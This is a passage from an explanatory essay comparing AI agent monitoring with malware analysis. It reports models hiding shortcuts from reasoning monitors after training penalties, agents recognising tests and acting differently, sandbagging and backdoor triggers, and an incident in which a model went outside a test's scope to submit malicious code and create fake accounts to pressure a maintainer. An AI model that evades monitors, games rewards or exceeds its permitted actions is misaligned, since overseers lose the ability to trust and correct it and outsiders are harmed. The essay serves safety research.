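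Google later got a similar result by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which measure three different things:

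- Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training.
- Features of the model's solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all its shortcuts.

The share of shortcuts that the model discussed fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative fall of 28%. The first figure does not mean that the number it discussed fell by 61%, because that would require shortcuts overall to have become much rarer, and the second figure suggests they became more common. None of the figures gives the share of tasks on which the model took a shortcut.

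The table applies the third figure to a monitor. It assumes that the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. It also assumes that the monitor catches 80% of the shortcuts the model mentions and 52% of those it doesn't, which are METR's averages for monitors that can and can't see the model's reasoning.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
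| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Silent | 112 | 459 |
| Caught | 769 | 880 |
| Missed | 231 | 380 |

On these assumptions, the true positive rate falls from 77% to 70% and misses rise by about two thirds. A program that only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would do much worse, because it would report a large improvement while the behaviour deteriorated.

In a comparable Google run, where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts in the other run. Two small runs are not enough to establish how large the effect would be in a production model. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

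Such a policy may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call readable reasoning a "fragile opportunity" for safety. Their co-authors came from several competing AI companies, which suggests the concern is widely shared. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, Guan, Wang and colleagues report that monitoring the reasoning works on today's models but may stop working under different training methods or data, or simply as models grow.

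Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures the ability did not yet exist. A monitor therefore can't assume that a model's reasoning is a complete record, although the ability to control reasoning isn't evidence that a model uses it to hide anything.

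### Tests that a model can recognise

Security researchers have long known that some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects a sandbox. Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, an article from March 2026, argue that tests of AI agents can fail in the same way. Their argument is about testing methods, and they write that they "do not claim that agents are malware". It runs as follows:

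1. A test measures how an agent behaves under the conditions of the test.
2. An agent with tools can observe many of those conditions, such as the files on the computer or the way other programs respond.
3. If some of them differ from real use, the agent's behaviour can depend on the difference.
4. Its behaviour in the test may then be unrepresentative of its behaviour in use, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal this.

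An agent could come to behave differently when watched even if it has no goal, because of deliberate training, badly designed rewards or the wording of its instructions. Aonzo and colleagues consider the risk plausible when an agent works over many steps, can examine its surroundings and is under some pressure to appear safe. Most commercial coding agents meet the first two conditions, and whether they meet the third depends on how their developers train and select them.

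The article reports no experiments of its own, so the evidence that behaviour can depend on such cues comes from earlier work. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared, such as a different year in the prompt. The behaviour stayed hidden in ordinary testing and survived standard safety training. In other studies, models deliberately did badly on particular tests of ability while performing normally elsewhere. Researchers have also found that a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity can tell test prompts from real ones, and that this becomes easier in larger models. Aonzo and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. It comes from controlled experiments, which show that each of these effects is possible but not how often deployed agents behave this way.

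The article makes five recommendations, which draw on decades of malware analysis:

- List what the agent can observe about a test, and what it might gain by behaving differently.
- Run the same tasks in several versions of the test environment and report the worst result.
- Let the agent work in a realistic copy of its normal setting, but hold back any action that can't be undone.
- Treat an agent's attempts to examine the test environment as a warning sign, and limit what it can find out.
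- Repeat the tests at unpredictable times after release.

Reporting the worst result matters because an average can hide a problem. If an agent misbehaves in 0%, 0%, 1% and 8% of runs in four environments, the average is 2.25%, but someone whose system resembles the fourth environment should expect a rate of about 8%. The worst result is partly due to chance, though. With 20 environments, 100 runs in each and a true rate of 2% everywhere, the highest observed rate will typically be about 5%. A second batch of runs in the worst environment would show whether its high rate was due to chance.

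Varied and repeated tests make evasion harder, because the agent has to recognise all of them. If an agent recognises 95% of tests, always misbehaves in the rest, and makes independent errors, it has a 64% chance of giving itself away at least once in 20 tests and an over 99% chance in 100. But if all the tests share an obvious flaw, it may recognise every one. Rare misbehaviour is also much harder to find. If the agent misbehaves in only one in 1,000 of the sessions it takes to be real, the developer would need about 60,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Aonzo and colleagues did not test how well their recommendations work, and realistic environments are expensive to build in such numbers.

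### When a model suspects a test

A model may say that it thinks it is in a test, or the suspicion may be visible only in its internal activity. Anthropic looks for the second kind when it audits its models. An investigator examines readouts of this activity for each test transcript, and a judge scores how strongly they link an awareness of being tested to something the model chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post from November 2026, cheema (2026) collected the share of transcripts with a clear link:

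| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. The size of the effect matters a great deal. If s is the share of tests that the model recognises, then:

measured rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

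If Mythos 5.2 recognised 43% of tests and never misbehaved in those, the measured rate of misbehaviour would be 57% of the rate in the tests it didn't recognise, and the rate in real use could be about 1.75 times the measured one. That error is moderate compared with the drop Kaya and colleagues found when they moved malware detectors from sandboxes to users' machines. At 95% recognition, the real rate could be 20 times the measured one. Both calculations assume that the recognised tests are otherwise like the rest, and that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If the model behaves the same when it suspects a test, no correction is needed. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks for this consistency "whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed".

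Models can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no harm resulted. The model had wrongly stated that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation.

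In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in a simulated copy with Mythos 5 and other models. Mythos 5 again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The model's stated belief that its targets were simulated therefore probably did not cause the attacks. A monitor that accepted "this is only a test" as an innocent explanation would have missed the most serious behaviour.

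Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, and their output more often stated that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The attack rate alone can't settle this. In an invented example, an older model's output states that it is being tested in 30% of runs and a newer one's in 65%, and neither model attacks in those runs. If each attacks in 29% of the other runs, the overall rate falls from 20% to 10% without any change in how the models behave in situations they treat as real.

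Comparing only the runs in which the models don't mention a test would help, but a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. The same doubt applies to other encouraging test results. For example, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

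*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* reports that some models say they are in a simulation when they are in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### How far agents resemble malware

An antivirus company usually sees only the finished malware, whereas an AI developer can search nearly everything its model has done. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

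No malware researcher has records like these, but the search had limits. An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a group that included the fourth incident. That incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The larger search looked for signs of internet access, so it provides little evidence about misbehaviour that doesn't involve the internet. Its second stage also used Claude to judge Claude, and a model may share the blind spots of the model it is checking.

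Developers can also retrain their models, whereas antivirus companies can't change how criminals behave. Retraining is safest when it removes the cause of the misbehaviour, as a change of instructions partly did for OpenAI's coding agents. Retraining that only penalises what a monitor flags may produce the subtle shortcuts described earlier. Retraining may also fail to remove the behaviour, as standard safety training did in the experiment with hidden triggers.

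Restrictions limit the harm an AI agent can do even when its misbehaviour goes undetected, just as safer operating systems limit what undetected malware can do. For example, an agent without internet access can't attack an outside project, and AISI no longer gives agents that access by default. Restrictions also make agents somewhat less useful, since people want agents that can send messages and change files.

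The most important difference between malware and AI agents may be motive. Malware writers earn money by evading detection, while an agent may have no reason to evade it and may misbehave simply because it is too eager to finish its task, as in many of Transluce's severe cases. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. Showing that a model couldn't evade a monitor even if it tried would be stronger evidence. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues take this approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which tests for two abilities a model would need to pursue a hidden aim. That evidence will weaken as models become more capable, but evidence about motives could hold if the training that shaped those motives is sound.

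A penalty in training can teach a model to evade a monitor even if the model has no motive or intention to do so. The developer then pays for the evasion, whereas with malware the criminals pay for the disguise themselves.

Defenders currently have an advantage in speed. A malware author can test a new disguise within minutes, but a released model usually stays the same until its developer trains it again. It can't carry lessons from being caught in one session into the next unless it keeps notes or can read other agents' records, as Vaid's agents could. Within a session, however, a capable agent could notice that an action was blocked and try another without human involvement. OpenAI's agent that tried several ways around a restriction did something close to this, though it was trying to finish its task. Such adaptation would take only a little extra computing.

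Malware also comes from many authors who make different mistakes, while millions of AI sessions may run on copies of one model. Suppose copies of an agent attempt the same forbidden act in 1,000 sessions, and a monitor misses 1% of such acts on average. If the misses are independent, the monitor misses about ten acts and alerts the developer to the other 990. If all the copies act in the same way, there might instead be a 99% chance that the monitor catches every act and a 1% chance that it misses them all. The average number of misses is ten either way, but if the monitor misses every act, the developer might learn nothing until the harm is done.

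Having many copies of an AI system helps the defender too, if the monitor has a small chance of catching each act. With a chance of one in 1,000, it would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 attempts, though someone would still have to pick out that flag from the false ones. The developer could then correct or withdraw every copy that it runs itself, whereas catching one criminal's malware does not stop other criminals.
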